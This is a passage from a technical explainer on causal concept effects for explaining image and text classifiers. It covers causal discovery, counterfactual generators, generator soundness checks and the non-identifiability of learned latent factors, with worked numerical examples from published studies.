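h = 0.08 + 0.52 · wrinkles + 0.8 · pseudo-concept

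This predicts every score exactly, but the weight on wrinkles is still 0.52.

The pseudo-concept can also reduce the error by correcting a poor fit to a person, without correcting the weight on wrinkles. Gao and Chen estimate an effect as the fitted model's prediction after the change, minus the explained model's output before it. Take a person with wrinkles and grey hair, who scores 1.0, and remove the wrinkles. The true effect is −0.2. A regression on wrinkles alone predicts 0.08 after the change, so the estimate is −0.92. Adding the pseudo-concept raises the prediction to 0.48, so the estimate is −0.52.

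### Graphs that the data can't tell apart

Once the concepts are chosen, they have to be connected with causal arrows. For faces, common knowledge is enough to draw many of the arrows, since we know that ageing turns hair grey and that dyeing hair doesn't change a person's age. On harder subjects, experts often disagree. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti et al., 2025) describes how five experts drew substantially different causal graphs of Alzheimer's disease. The final graph kept the arrows that at least two of them had drawn.

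Causal discovery, which infers arrows from patterns in data, doesn't depend on such votes, but it can't always tell which way an arrow should point. In the invented population, 25% of people are old and grey, 25% are old and not grey, 5% are young and grey, and 45% are young and not grey. We can produce these figures by making half the people old, then giving grey hair to half of the old and a tenth of the young. We can also make 30% of people grey first, then make 83% of them and 36% of the rest old. Both procedures give the same four percentages, so no amount of such data can show which is right. As Srivastava and colleagues explain, choosing a direction between two correlated variables takes extra assumptions, such as limits on the shape of the noise, or help from an expert.

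Concept effects depend heavily on the direction of the arrow between age and hair. If age affects hair, the total effect of age on the score is 0.52. If hair affected age, making someone old would change only their wrinkles, so the effect of age would be 0.2. The effect of grey hair would rise from 0.8 to 0.90, because grey hair would also cause wrinkles through age.

Graphs that imply the same independences among the variables form an equivalence class. The PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, searches for this class rather than a single graph. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes the link between any two that are independent, either on their own or with other variables held fixed. It then adds arrowheads wherever the pattern of independences requires them.

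Three variables are sometimes enough to determine which way the causal arrows point. Suppose hair looks pale in a photograph if it is grey or if the flash fired. Age and flash are unrelated overall, but among people whose hair looks pale, those photographed without flash are more likely to be old. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern requires arrows from both age and flash into pale hair. This reasoning also assumes that variables are independent in the data because an arrow is missing, not because two effects happen to cancel out.

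### Hidden causes and selection

The PC algorithm assumes that no unlisted variable affects two listed ones. Concept lists are rarely that complete, so Sani and colleagues used the FCI algorithm instead, which can draw three kinds of link between a concept and the prediction ŷ. A plain arrow means the concept is a cause of ŷ. A two-headed arrow means an unlisted variable affects both. An arrow with a circle at its tail means the concept may be a cause of ŷ, share an unlisted cause with it, or both.

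Sani and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 simulated images of simple shapes. Vertical bars and circles made a target response more likely. Horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the response. They trained a neural network to predict the response from the pixels and deliberately left circles off the concept list. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's prediction and correctly put a two-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction, a sign that the list was missing a concept.

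The algorithm could rule out rectangles as a cause only because the list included horizontal bars. Among images with the same vertical bars, horizontal bars are unrelated to the prediction. If rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would affect it too, by making rectangles more likely. So rectangles can't be a cause, and their correlation with the prediction must have another source.

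Correlations can also come from the way people assembled the dataset. Suppose that half of men and half of women smile for the camera. A picture agency keeps every photograph of a man and every photograph of a smiling woman, but only one in four photographs of women who aren't smiling. In its collection, 80% of the women smile and 50% of the men do, although gender has no effect on smiling. Someone who has only the collection can't tell whether the difference comes from the agency's selection or from women smiling more.

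### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues then explained two classifiers of real images. One sorted birds into nine groups, such as sparrows, with 87% accuracy, using 3,538 photographs for training and testing. The other detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy, using only 239 images. For each classifier, they ran FCI on the concept labels and the predictions, adding only the rule that ŷ can't cause a concept. They repeated this on 50 resampled versions of the bird data and 100 of the X-ray data, and counted how often FCI identified each concept as a cause or possible cause of ŷ.

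For birds, wing shape and wing pattern gave the most stable results, followed by tail shape. For X-rays, the most stable results came from effusion (fluid around the lungs), atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and infiltration (abnormal material in the lung tissue). SHAP and LIME, another input attribution method, highlighted large parts of the bird or the lung and couldn't separate wing shape from wing pattern.

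The procedure needs only the model's predictions, so an outsider could use it to audit a proprietary model, and nobody has to build an image generator. But it only sorts concepts into causes, possible causes and non-causes, and doesn't give the size of any effect.

The X-ray results also have a selection problem. The 119 images without pneumonia were ones for which the radiologist had reported no findings, so the seven concepts occurred only in pneumonia cases. The concepts are therefore associated with pneumonia, and so with the predictions of any reasonably accurate network, whatever image features it uses. FCI can represent selection with additional kinds of link, but the researchers set these aside as irrelevant to their purposes.

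The three findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia, which Sani and colleagues found reassuring, but this shows only that the results agree with what the network ought to use. For future work, they suggest a better check, which is to edit an X-ray to realistically show effusion and see whether the prediction changes.

### Why a good fit doesn't identify the graph

We might hope to choose a graph by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Moreira and colleagues train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the explained model by way of a concept graph. The surrogate learns the strengths of the arrows, but the arrows themselves have to come from experts or a discovery algorithm. It computes the probability of concept k as

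ĉₖ = σ( bₖ + σ⁻¹(uₖ) + Σⱼ wⱼₖ · σ⁻¹(ĉⱼ) )

where the sum runs over the concepts with arrows into k, wⱼₖ is the strength of an arrow, uₖ is what the surrogate reads from the input about concept k, and bₖ is a constant. The function σ turns log odds into probabilities. The surrogate computes ŷ in the same way from the concepts that point to it, but without a term of its own from the input.

*DiConStruct* applies this to a classifier that recognises warblers and to a neural network that detects fraudulent purchases. For each model, it uses graphs from three discovery algorithms and a fourth graph in which every concept points to ŷ and none affects another. The appendix gives the fidelity for each graph, which is 100% minus the average gap between the surrogate's output and the model's.

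| Source of the graph | Warbler classifier | Fraud detector |
|---|---|---|
| ICA-LiNGAM | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| NO TEARS | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| PC | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| No arrows between concepts | 93.8% | 96.4% |

The graph without arrows between concepts does about as well as the others, so we can't use fidelity to determine which graph is true. In another version of the surrogate, the strengths of the arrows vary from case to case, and every graph reaches at least 98% fidelity. But that version takes the explained model's output as an input, which makes the model much easier to imitate.

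Moreira and colleagues call their concept scores total effects, but they compute them by changing one concept while holding the others fixed, which gives direct effects.

The choice of graph can matter more in other methods. Biswas and colleagues explained the same image classifiers using two kinds of graph, one from a discovery algorithm and one from a common-sense template in which objects affect colours and shapes. For one class of kitchen utensils, the top concepts were fairly similar under both graphs, but their order was reversed.

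### Asking a language model

Language models are a cheap substitute for experts, and the celebrity study used one to choose the directions of arrows. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, tested 12 open-weight models on six published graphs, asking about each ordered pair of variables whether the first directly causes the second. The models' answer was wrongly yes for 40% of the pairs with only an indirect influence (as when exposure to a virus leads to infection, which leads to a positive test), 36% of the pairs whose arrow runs the other way, and 28% of the other pairs without an arrow. For more than 80% of the errors on indirect and reversed pairs, the models' stated confidence was 80% or higher.

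For concept effects, reversed arrows are a greater worry than unnecessary ones. If we estimate the arrows' strengths from data, an unnecessary arrow in the right direction usually does little harm, because its strength can come out close to zero. But reversing the arrow between age and hair changed the effect of age from 0.52 to 0.2. The largest models tested had about 70 billion parameters. Stronger models may do better, though on the largest graphs the bigger models barely improved on the smaller ones.

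Language models may score well on well-known graphs because they have memorised them. Srivastava and colleagues found that a method based on a language model scored 0.93 out of 1 on Asia, a standard graph about lung disease, but only 0.54 on the newer Alzheimer's graph. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano could recite Asia almost perfectly but recalled little or nothing of four other graphs. But memory doesn't explain every success. *DMCD* (2026) combines a language model with statistical tests and reports that probes for memorised graphs found no sign of them.

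*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models should not be used to decide which arrows to draw, partly because adding their output to a discovery algorithm undermines the algorithm's theoretical guarantees. Kumar and colleagues would allow that output as weak evidence that someone then checks. The results on the Alzheimer's graph favour this milder view. When Srivastava and colleagues gave the language model's graph to the PC algorithm as prior knowledge, the score rose to 0.67, higher than the language model or the PC algorithm achieved alone.

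### Why direct effects depend on the list

Even with a correct graph, the length of the concept list affects some of the answers. The table shows the effect of age on the score in the invented example for each of four concept lists.

| Concepts on the list | Total effect of age | Direct effect of age |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Age, wrinkles | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Age, grey hair | 0.52 | 0.20 |
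| Age, wrinkles, grey hair | 0.52 | 0 |

Wrinkles and grey hair are mediators, meaning that age affects the score through them. Adding mediators to the list of concepts doesn't change the total effect of age, because an ageing person's hair turns grey with the same probability whether or not we list "grey hair". But the direct effect depends on which mediators we list, because each one we add and hold fixed blocks another route from age to the score. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a photograph records only what is visible. If the list included every physical sign of age, the direct effect of age would be zero for any classifier of photographs.

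A direct effect of zero may therefore mean only that the list of concepts is thorough. Two studies of the same model can correctly report different direct effects because their lists differ, so every report of a direct effect should state which concepts were held fixed.

The total effect stays at 0.52 only if the unlisted signs of age change along with age. If the concept-to-input map leaves the wrinkles unchanged, the result will be too small. It will also be too small if grey hair is on the list but the graph has no arrow from age to grey hair. The calculation then gives a total effect of 0.20.

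### When two graphs are defensible

Suppose a model scores how friendly people look, adding 0.5 for a smile and ignoring gender. Our only data are a picture agency's collection, in which 80% of women and 50% of men smile. If we think social expectations lead women to smile more, we will draw an arrow from gender to smiling and find that gender has a total effect of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on the score. If we suspect that the difference comes from how the agency selected its pictures, we will leave the arrow out and find no effect. Bjøru and colleagues faced a similar choice with their celebrity photographs and kept the arrow.

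The explanation should then report both numbers and identify the arrow that makes them differ, since their average, 0.075, would be wrong under either graph. It should also identify results that don't depend on the choice of graph, such as the 0.5 that a smile adds here. If there are too many plausible graphs to list, it can give the range of the effect across them and state whether any of them changes the effect's sign or the ranking of the concepts.

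Resampling the data, as Sani and colleagues did, shows how much an arrow depends on chance, but it won't reveal the effect of selection, because every resample of the agency's collection has the same selection built in. It would be more useful to ask the agency how it chooses its photographs, or to count the smiles in some that it rejected.

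## Producing the input that a changed concept would have caused

According to the causal graph, making a young man old would also give him wrinkles and perhaps grey hair. But the explained model h takes a photograph as input, not a list of concepts, and nobody has a photograph of the man as he would have looked. If a dataset has concept labels, researchers can train a network on it to approximate the concept-to-input map α, then use that network to generate the missing photograph.

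### From a real photograph to a counterfactual one

In the invented population, h = 0.2 · wrinkles + 0.8 · grey hair. For a young man with neither, the calculation has five steps.

1. **Encode.** Split his photograph into concepts z (young, no wrinkles, hair not grey) and residual factors w (the shape of his face, the pose, the light). The concepts come from labels, and an encoder network computes w.
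2. **Change the concept.** Set his age to old.
3. **Update its descendants.** Every old person in this population has wrinkles, so he gets them. A tenth of the young and half of the old have grey hair. If ageing never reverses greying, 10% of people are grey at any age, 40% go grey with age and 50% never do. He isn't grey yet, so he would be grey when old with probability 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44.
4. **Decode.** Run α on the new concepts and the old w. This gives two pictures of him as an old man, one with grey hair and one without.
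5. **Run h.** The pictures score 1.0 and 0.2, which average 0.56 when weighted by their probabilities. His real photograph scores 0, so the effect of age for him is 0.56.

The new picture is x' = α(z', E(x, z)), where E is the encoder and z' is the updated concepts. An editing app that only added wrinkles would skip the third step and give an effect of 0.2. An image generator given only the prompt "old man" would skip the first step and produce a picture of a different person.

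The residual factors are the main difficulty because they have no labels. The encoder has to learn to extract everything about a picture except its concepts.

### Learning the map with an autoencoder

Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short code, which plays the part of w, and its decoder tries to redraw the picture from the code and the concept labels. Training a standard conditional VAE maximises

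E[log p(x | w, z)] − β · KL( q(w | x, z) ‖ p(w) )

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, that grows with the amount of information the code carries about the picture. Using the labels adds no penalty, so the model scores better if it takes hair colour from the label and leaves it out of the code. If the code also contained hair colour, the decoder could ignore the label, and changing the label would not change the picture. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes this failure and uses it to explain why a larger β can make a generator follow its labels better.

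Goyal and colleagues produced pairs of pictures in two ways. In the first, they sampled a random code, decoded it once with the concept and once without, and compared the classifier's outputs. This estimates the average effect of the concept, but not the effect for a particular photograph. In the second, they encoded a real picture, flipped its concept label, decoded it, and compared the classifier's outputs on the original and decoded pictures.

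They tested both on images they could alter exactly, so they knew the true effects. In one dataset, a classifier separates horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept is whether the bar is red or green. In another, it separates bathrooms from showers, and the concept is an object pasted into the scene. They varied how strongly the concept correlated with the class in the training data. The last column of the table shows the difference in average output between unaltered images with the concept and those without it.

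| Images | Concept in each class | True effect | Random codes | Encoded pictures | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Scenes | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Scenes | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

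Random codes always came within about 0.06 of the truth, while the plain difference was always too large. Encoding real pictures worked less well, missing about half of the effect in two of the six rows and nearly all of it in another. A likely reason is that the code for a real red bar still contained some of its redness, so flipping the label changed the colour only partly. A random code has no such connection to the colour. On a third dataset, of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own typical colour, both estimates were within 0.005 of the truth.

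No true effect was available for celebrity faces, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with those from another generator, StarGAN. The estimates were close, but this is weaker evidence because two generators can make the same mistake.

They also proposed two tests for such cases. The first treats the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect on any reasonably accurate classifier. The second adds a dummy concept assigned by coin toss, which should have no effect. On the coloured digits, the label had an effect of 0.152 on a scale with a maximum of 0.2, and the dummy had an effect of 0.003. Failing either test suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but estimates that pass both can still be wrong.

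### When one concept changes another

This VAE changes one concept and leaves the others unchanged, so it omits the third step. Parafita and Vitrià concentrated on that step. For each concept, they trained a small network that takes the values of the concept's causes and returns a probability distribution. They then described what an image generator would need in order to use the results.

The generator should be able to draw any combination of concepts that an intervention can produce, however rare in the data. Training should reward resemblance to the original only in the residual factors, since the concepts are supposed to change. A critic network should also reject unrealistic pictures, but this can make rare combinations harder to draw. A critic trained on celebrity photographs treats a woman with a moustache as unrealistic, so the generator may also make her face more masculine when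 it adds the moustache. Parafita and Vitrià considered two face editors trained this way and argued that the editors' picture quality fell as more attributes changed at once.

They used 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that contains every combination of six factors, so they could look up each counterfactual picture instead of training their own generator. They invented a causal structure in which a hidden coin toss, called the type, affected the floor colour, and trained a classifier to guess the type. They also discarded scenes outside a narrow range of brightness, which made wall colour correlate with type although neither affects the other.

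For one scene that the classifier got wrong, they changed each factor in turn and averaged the classifier's output over 100 samples for each value. Only changing the floor colour could correct the mistake. The floor's hue was between 0.2 and 0.4, and the classifier would have been right if it had been between 0.6 and 0.9. Looking up pictures amounts to having a perfect α, so the experiment tested the rest of the method but not α, which is the hardest part for photographs.

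Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, supplied both the generator and a way to recover the noise. They modelled numerical concepts with normalising flows, which are flexible functions that can run exactly backwards, and the image with a conditional VAE. They also found a way to keep detail that the decoder can't draw. In the version they tested, the counterfactual picture is

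x' = x + [ μ(w, z') − μ(w, z) ]

where μ is the decoder's output. The decoder draws the picture twice, with the new concepts and with the old ones, and only the difference between the two drawings is added to the original.

They tested this on handwritten digits whose brightness depended on the thickness of the strokes:

brightness = 64 + 191 · σ(0.5 · noise + 2 · thickness − 5)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a digit has a thickness of 1.5 and a brightness of 110. Solving for the noise gives 1.7. If we increase the thickness to 3.5 and keep the noise at 1.7, the brightness rises to 245. A generator without an arrow from thickness to brightness would leave the brightness at 110.

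Because Pawlowski and colleagues had written the process that made the digits, they could compare each generated picture with the true counterfactual. When they increased thickness by 2, the full model's average error per pixel was 17.6. The error was 31.8 without the arrow from thickness to brightness, and 41.6 for a model in which the picture depended on neither concept and so didn't change. The last two models used similar networks, so much of the accuracy came from the causal graph.

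They also applied the method to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the fluid-filled ventricles as concepts. Increasing a person's age in the model enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, while the pattern of folds stayed recognisably the same. Nobody has the true counterfactual scan, but the researchers suggest approximating it by scanning the same person again a few years later, and few other subjects allow such a close approximation.

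### Sharper pictures

VAEs often produce blurry faces, and a classifier may respond to the blur. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) instead trained an encoder and a generator against a critic. The critic receives a picture, a code and the concept labels. They trained it to distinguish real pictures paired with the encoder's codes from generated pictures paired with the random codes that produced them, and trained the encoder and generator to make the two kinds of pair hard to distinguish. This makes the pictures realistic, but the redrawing of a photograph may still differ from the original, so they then trained the encoder further to reduce that difference.

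The redrawing still wasn't exact, so Dash and colleagues compared the classifier's output on the counterfactual with its output on the unaltered redrawing, not on the photograph. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.70, its unaltered redrawing 0.60, and the redrawing with blond hair 0.55. The effect of blond hair is −0.05. Comparing with the photograph would give −0.15, of which −0.10 comes from redrawing the face.

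They used the generator to study a classifier that labels celebrities as attractive or not. Making the hair black and the skin pale changed 18% of the labels, and 94% of those changes were from "not attractive" to "attractive". Black hair alone changed 10% of the labels, and 59% of those changes were in the same direction, so pale skin probably accounts for most of the bias. Mirroring the picture, which should make no difference, changed 7% of the labels, about equally in each direction. Some of the changes under any edit therefore come from instability in the classifier, so the imbalance between the two directions is more informative than the total number of changes.

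A realistic input can still be incorrect. On the thick and thin digits, the adversarial method set thickness less accurately than the earlier method, with a median error of 0.41 against 0.25, but set brightness slightly more accurately. Dash and colleagues called their generator an early prototype unsuitable for deployment, because it relies on an accurate causal graph and may fail in unknown ways.

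More recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. Some versions can also run in reverse, turning a photograph into a pattern of noise that serves as w. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) writes the counterfactual as f(f⁻¹(x, z), z'), running the generator backwards with the original concepts and then forwards with the new ones. The causal steps are the same as with a VAE.

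### Editing text with a language model

For text, a language model can do the encoding, updating and decoding in a single edit. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) put the causal graph into the prompt, which also specifies the concept to change, its new value and the concepts to hold fixed.

Suppose h scores job applications, and we want to know the effect of having ten years' experience instead of one. The type of job affects both how experienced its applicants are and what they write, so it is a confounder and the edit should hold it fixed. People with more experience have more achievements to list in the letter, so those achievements are a mediator. The edit should let them change if we want the total effect and hold them fixed if we want the direct effect.

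The language model's assumptions about people now take the place of α. If it tends to write experienced applicants' letters in a more formal style, that formality becomes part of the estimated effect of experience, whether or not real applicants write that way. Gat and colleagues found that averaging over several edits improved the estimates. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences in wording, but it doesn't remove a tendency that appears in every edit.

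They also proved that approximate counterfactuals rank concepts in the order of their true effects, while any method that uses only correlations ranks them wrongly in some cases. The first half of the proof shows that the average prediction on the approximate counterfactuals equals the average prediction under the real intervention. This equality may not hold if an edit changes formality along with experience, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct ranking for any particular language model.

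### Matching to a real example

It takes less work to find a real letter from somebody who has ten years' experience and is otherwise similar, then subtract the original letter's score from the matching letter's score. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) describes a simple version, which picks another real text with the concept labels the counterfactual should have.

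Gat and colleagues made the search more precise by training a network to represent each text as a list of numbers. Training moves a text's representation closer to those of its correct edits and of real texts that would be valid matches, and further from those of edits that changed the wrong concept. A language model writes the edits, but only during training. After that, the match is the nearest text with the other concept value, and finding it is up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit.

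Matching does not hold the individual's residual factors fixed. The second letter comes from a different person, who may spell badly or have gone to a better-known university, which also affects h's prediction. Over many pairs, these differences average out if they are unrelated to experience, so matching is better suited to estimating average effects than to explaining one decision. It also requires a suitable match, and some combinations never occur, such as wrinkles without reading glasses in the invented population.

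### Changing the model's internal representation

Another substitute for new text is to change what the model computes from the old text. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, did this with BERT, a language model that turns a text into numbers for a classifier to use. They gave BERT extra training with the loss

L = L(language) + L(control concepts) − λ · L(target concept)

The first two terms reward BERT for predicting missing words and for keeping information about the concepts that might be confounders. The third term is subtracted, which rewards BERT for making the target concept hard to predict, and λ sets the weight of this term. The researchers then trained a classifier on the altered BERT and compared its predictions with those of the original classifier on the same texts.

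They tested the method on short sentences about named people, which a classifier sorted by mood. They measured the true effect of gender by swapping names and pronouns. In data where gender correlated strongly with mood, the swap changed predictions by 0.210 and the method's estimate was 0.241. In data where the two were unrelated, the figures were 0.086 and 0.125. A method that erased gender without protecting other concepts gave much larger estimates, 0.437 and 0.313.

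These figures are close but measure different things, because a swap replaces one value of a concept with another, while CausaLM removes the concept. Suppose the original classifier gives a sentence a score of 0.7 for joy when it is about a woman and 0.5 when it is about a man. A classifier that can't detect gender would give both versions the same score. If that score is between 0.5 and 0.7, its distances from the two original scores average 0.1, half the effect of the swap. Estimates larger than the swap's effect therefore probably include other differences between the two classifiers.

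CausaLM doesn't produce a changed input, and it replaces part of h, so its explanation compares two models on the same text. Measuring the concept effect would require running one model on both the original text and the changed one. The explanation also measures only the size of each change, so it can't tell us which gender the classifier favours.

Lemberger and Saillenfest keep the classifier and edit the numbers it receives. They split a text's representation into two parts. When a concept has two values, such as male and female, one part lies along the line between the average representations of the two groups, and the other part contains no information about gender that a linear model could use. To change a man into a woman, they keep the second part, x⊥, and replace the first with the value that a linear regression on x⊥ predicts for texts about women:

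x' = ( W · x⊥ + b,  x⊥ )

where W and b are fitted to texts about women. The calculation is quick, and it allows changes between specific values. Where gender correlated with mood in the training data, the average estimated effect was 0.280, compared with 0.225 for real rewrites of the sentences. Where it didn't, the estimate was only 0.013, compared with 0.159.

The gap in the second case may come from the rewriting. Changing the name in a sentence shifts its representation in many small ways unrelated to the average difference between men and women. These shifts raise some predictions and lower others, but they don't cancel out because the measure counts only the size of each change. The edited representation doesn't include them. The larger number is therefore a better measure of what a particular rewrite does, while the smaller one may be a better measure of systematic bias.

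Both methods need access to the model's internals, and people can't read an altered representation to check whether the edit makes sense. The line between two group averages can also mix concepts. If women in the training texts are nurses more often than men are, moving a text's representation toward the women's average makes it both more feminine and more nurse-like.

### Checking a generator without the true counterfactual

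Any generator should pass certain tests, even when nobody knows what the correct picture looks like. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three such tests from properties that hold in every causal model. F(x, z, z') denotes the picture that the generator makes from x when the concepts change from z to z'.

- **Composition:** changing nothing returns the original, so F(x, z, z) should equal x.
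- **Reversibility:** a change can be undone, so making the man old and then young again should give back the first photograph.
- **Effectiveness:** the intended concept changes, so a checker that reads the concepts off the new picture should find z'.

To test whether other concepts stay the same, Monteiro and colleagues change one concept at a time, hold the rest fixed, and use the checker to measure all of them. But if the causal graph links two concepts, changing one should sometimes change the other, as when a change in age also changes grey hair. The generator should therefore receive the updated value of every concept, and the test should check whether the picture matches all of them.

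A comparison on coloured digits shows that passing one or two checks means little. The distances in the table are average differences between pixels, so lower is better.

| Generator | Distance after changing nothing | Correct digit after changing it | Distance after changing the digit and undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the original | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Ignores the original | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
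| Standard VAE | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) also points out that a generator that returns the original input is useless but gets perfect scores on two of the three measures. Unless one generator is better on all three, the scores don't show which is best.

Repeating a check can expose damage that builds up gradually. After the VAE had redrawn a digit ten times without changing its concepts, the distance from the original was 17.4, nearly as large as for a generator that doesn't use the original at all. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests also checking whether the order of changes affects the result. For example, adding glasses and then a smile should give the same picture as adding both at once.

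On faces, doing better on one check meant doing worse on the other. Monteiro and colleagues used a generator whose code had 42 layers, from coarse to fine. When they kept all 42 from the original photograph, the faces stayed close to it, with a distance of 3.7, but the generator often failed to add or remove a smile, and the checker's score was 0.85 out of 1. When they kept only eight layers, the score rose to 0.93 and the distance to 20.9. Failing to change smiles makes the effect of smiling look too small, and changing the rest of the face adds effects unrelated to smiling.

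Reversibility isn't always a fair test. If we add sunglasses to a face, the new picture no longer shows the eye colour, so even a perfect generator couldn't restore it from that picture alone. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that in most real cases it is hard to know whether a change can be undone.

A generator that passed every check perfectly would behave like some causal model, but not necessarily the true one. For example, it might add the same wrinkles to every man when it ages him and remove them when it makes him young again.

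### Two concepts changed under one name

The most serious errors come from correlations that the generator and h both learned from the same data. Suppose that wrinkles and reading glasses always occur together in the training photographs, and that h, a model that estimates age, adds 0.5 to its score for reading glasses and ignores wrinkles. An auditor trains a generator on the same photographs, with wrinkles but not glasses on the concept list. The generator therefore draws both whenever the label is "wrinkles". The score rises by 0.5, and the auditor reports that the model relies on wrinkles, a reasonable sign of age, when it actually relies on glasses and will mistake a young man who wears them for an older one.

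Here the auditor attributes the effect of an omitted concept to wrinkles, as happened when grey hair was missing from the list. The two effects can also cancel. If h added 0.3 for wrinkles and subtracted 0.3 for glasses, the auditor would find no effect.

Most of the checks would miss an edit that adds glasses along with wrinkles. Changing nothing still returns the original photograph, removing the wrinkles also removes the glasses, and the wrinkles appear when they should. A checker trained on the same photographs might use the glasses as evidence of wrinkles. Adding glasses to the concept list doesn't help by itself, because the two labels match in every photograph, so training can't determine which label goes with which pixels.

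Monteiro and colleagues produced this error on purpose by giving each digit its own typical colour. They trained a VAE on the coloured digits, told it to change the digit and keep the colour, and measured how far the colour moved, as a percentage of the full colour scale. The typical colours of neighbouring digits were 10 percentage points apart.

| Training data | Error in colour after changing only the digit |
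|---|---|
| Colour unrelated to digit | 1.5 |
| Each digit has its own colour | 14.2 |
| The same, resampled | 7.5 |
| Each digit has its own colour, except for 1% of images | 3.9 |
| The same, resampled | 3.1 |

Resampling means training the network on rare combinations more often, until digit and colour are unrelated in its training data. It can't create combinations that never occur, which is why exceptions to the usual pairing of digit and colour mattered more than resampling here. Colouring only one image in a hundred at random removed most of the error. Even the most biased datasets used by Goyal and colleagues had such exceptions, and their VAE was given the class label as well as the concept. This may be why their estimates from random codes stayed accurate when 99% of one class and 1% of the other had the concept.

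The checker also needs resampling. When Monteiro and colleagues trained one on the biased digits with 1% exceptions, its accuracy on digits was 90.7%, compared with 99.2% for a checker trained on unbiased data. Resampling raised it to 96.7%. The biased checkers still ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so they can help choose between generators, but their estimates of the remaining error are less reliable.

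A small set of photographs of people with wrinkles but no glasses, and of people with glasses but no wrinkles, would probably help the auditor more than a better network. If no such photographs exist, the auditor can still report the 0.5, but only as the combined effect of wrinkles and glasses.

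## Whether a learned factor is the concept it is named after

The generators in the previous section learned from photographs with concept labels. Many datasets have no labels for the concepts people ask about, so researchers train a network to summarise each photograph in a few numbers, called latent factors, from which it can redraw the photograph. They then vary one factor at a time and name it after what changes in the picture. If faces grow older as the third factor increases, they name it "age" and treat its effect on the prediction ŷ as the effect of age.

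Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues observe in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that most work on causality starts from variables already supplied. They call discovering those variables from raw observations, such as pixels, "causal representation learning". The main obstacle is that very different sets of factors can fit the same photographs equally well.

### One set of photographs, two sets of factors

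Suppose that the photographs in a set differ only in the person's age, z₁, and the brightness of the light, z₂. We measure each in standard deviations from its average, and the two are independent and Gaussian. The model being explained scores age and ignores light, so h = z₁.

Now rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

s₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2,  s₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Raising s₁ makes the person older and the light brighter, while raising s₂ makes the person older and the light dimmer. Each new factor has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so s₁ and s₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. A generator that converts s back to z before drawing will therefore produce the same photographs with the same frequencies as one that uses z directly, so collecting more photographs can't help us choose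 between the two versions.

The attributions, however, are different. Solving for z₁ gives

h = z₁ = 0.71 · s₁ + 0.71 · s₂

Someone who works with s₁ and s₂ will find that h uses both equally. If they name s₁ "age" and s₂ "dim light", they will report that dim light matters as much as age, although h ignores light. Rotating by other angles can give any two weights whose squares add up to 1. The data determine that sum, because it is the variance of the score. We can therefore say how much the two factors matter together, but not how much each one matters.

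### Why other distributions don't help by themselves

The example might seem to depend on the Gaussian distribution, which looks the same from every angle. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. Take two or more independent factors whose joint density is p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while

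∂fᵢ / ∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

We can build a function that makes every new factor depend on every old one by stretching each old factor until it is Gaussian, rotating the result, and undoing the stretching. Hyvärinen and Pajunen reached a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture.

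A network might still tend to find the right factors in practice, because its design favours some solutions over others. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors. They used six methods meant to produce disentangled factors, each of which responds to only one thing in the world. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models disentangled the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which fixes a network's starting values. Some runs did find good factors, but scores that need no labels, such as the accuracy of the redrawn pictures, did not reliably identify those runs.

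### Assumptions that rule out the rotation

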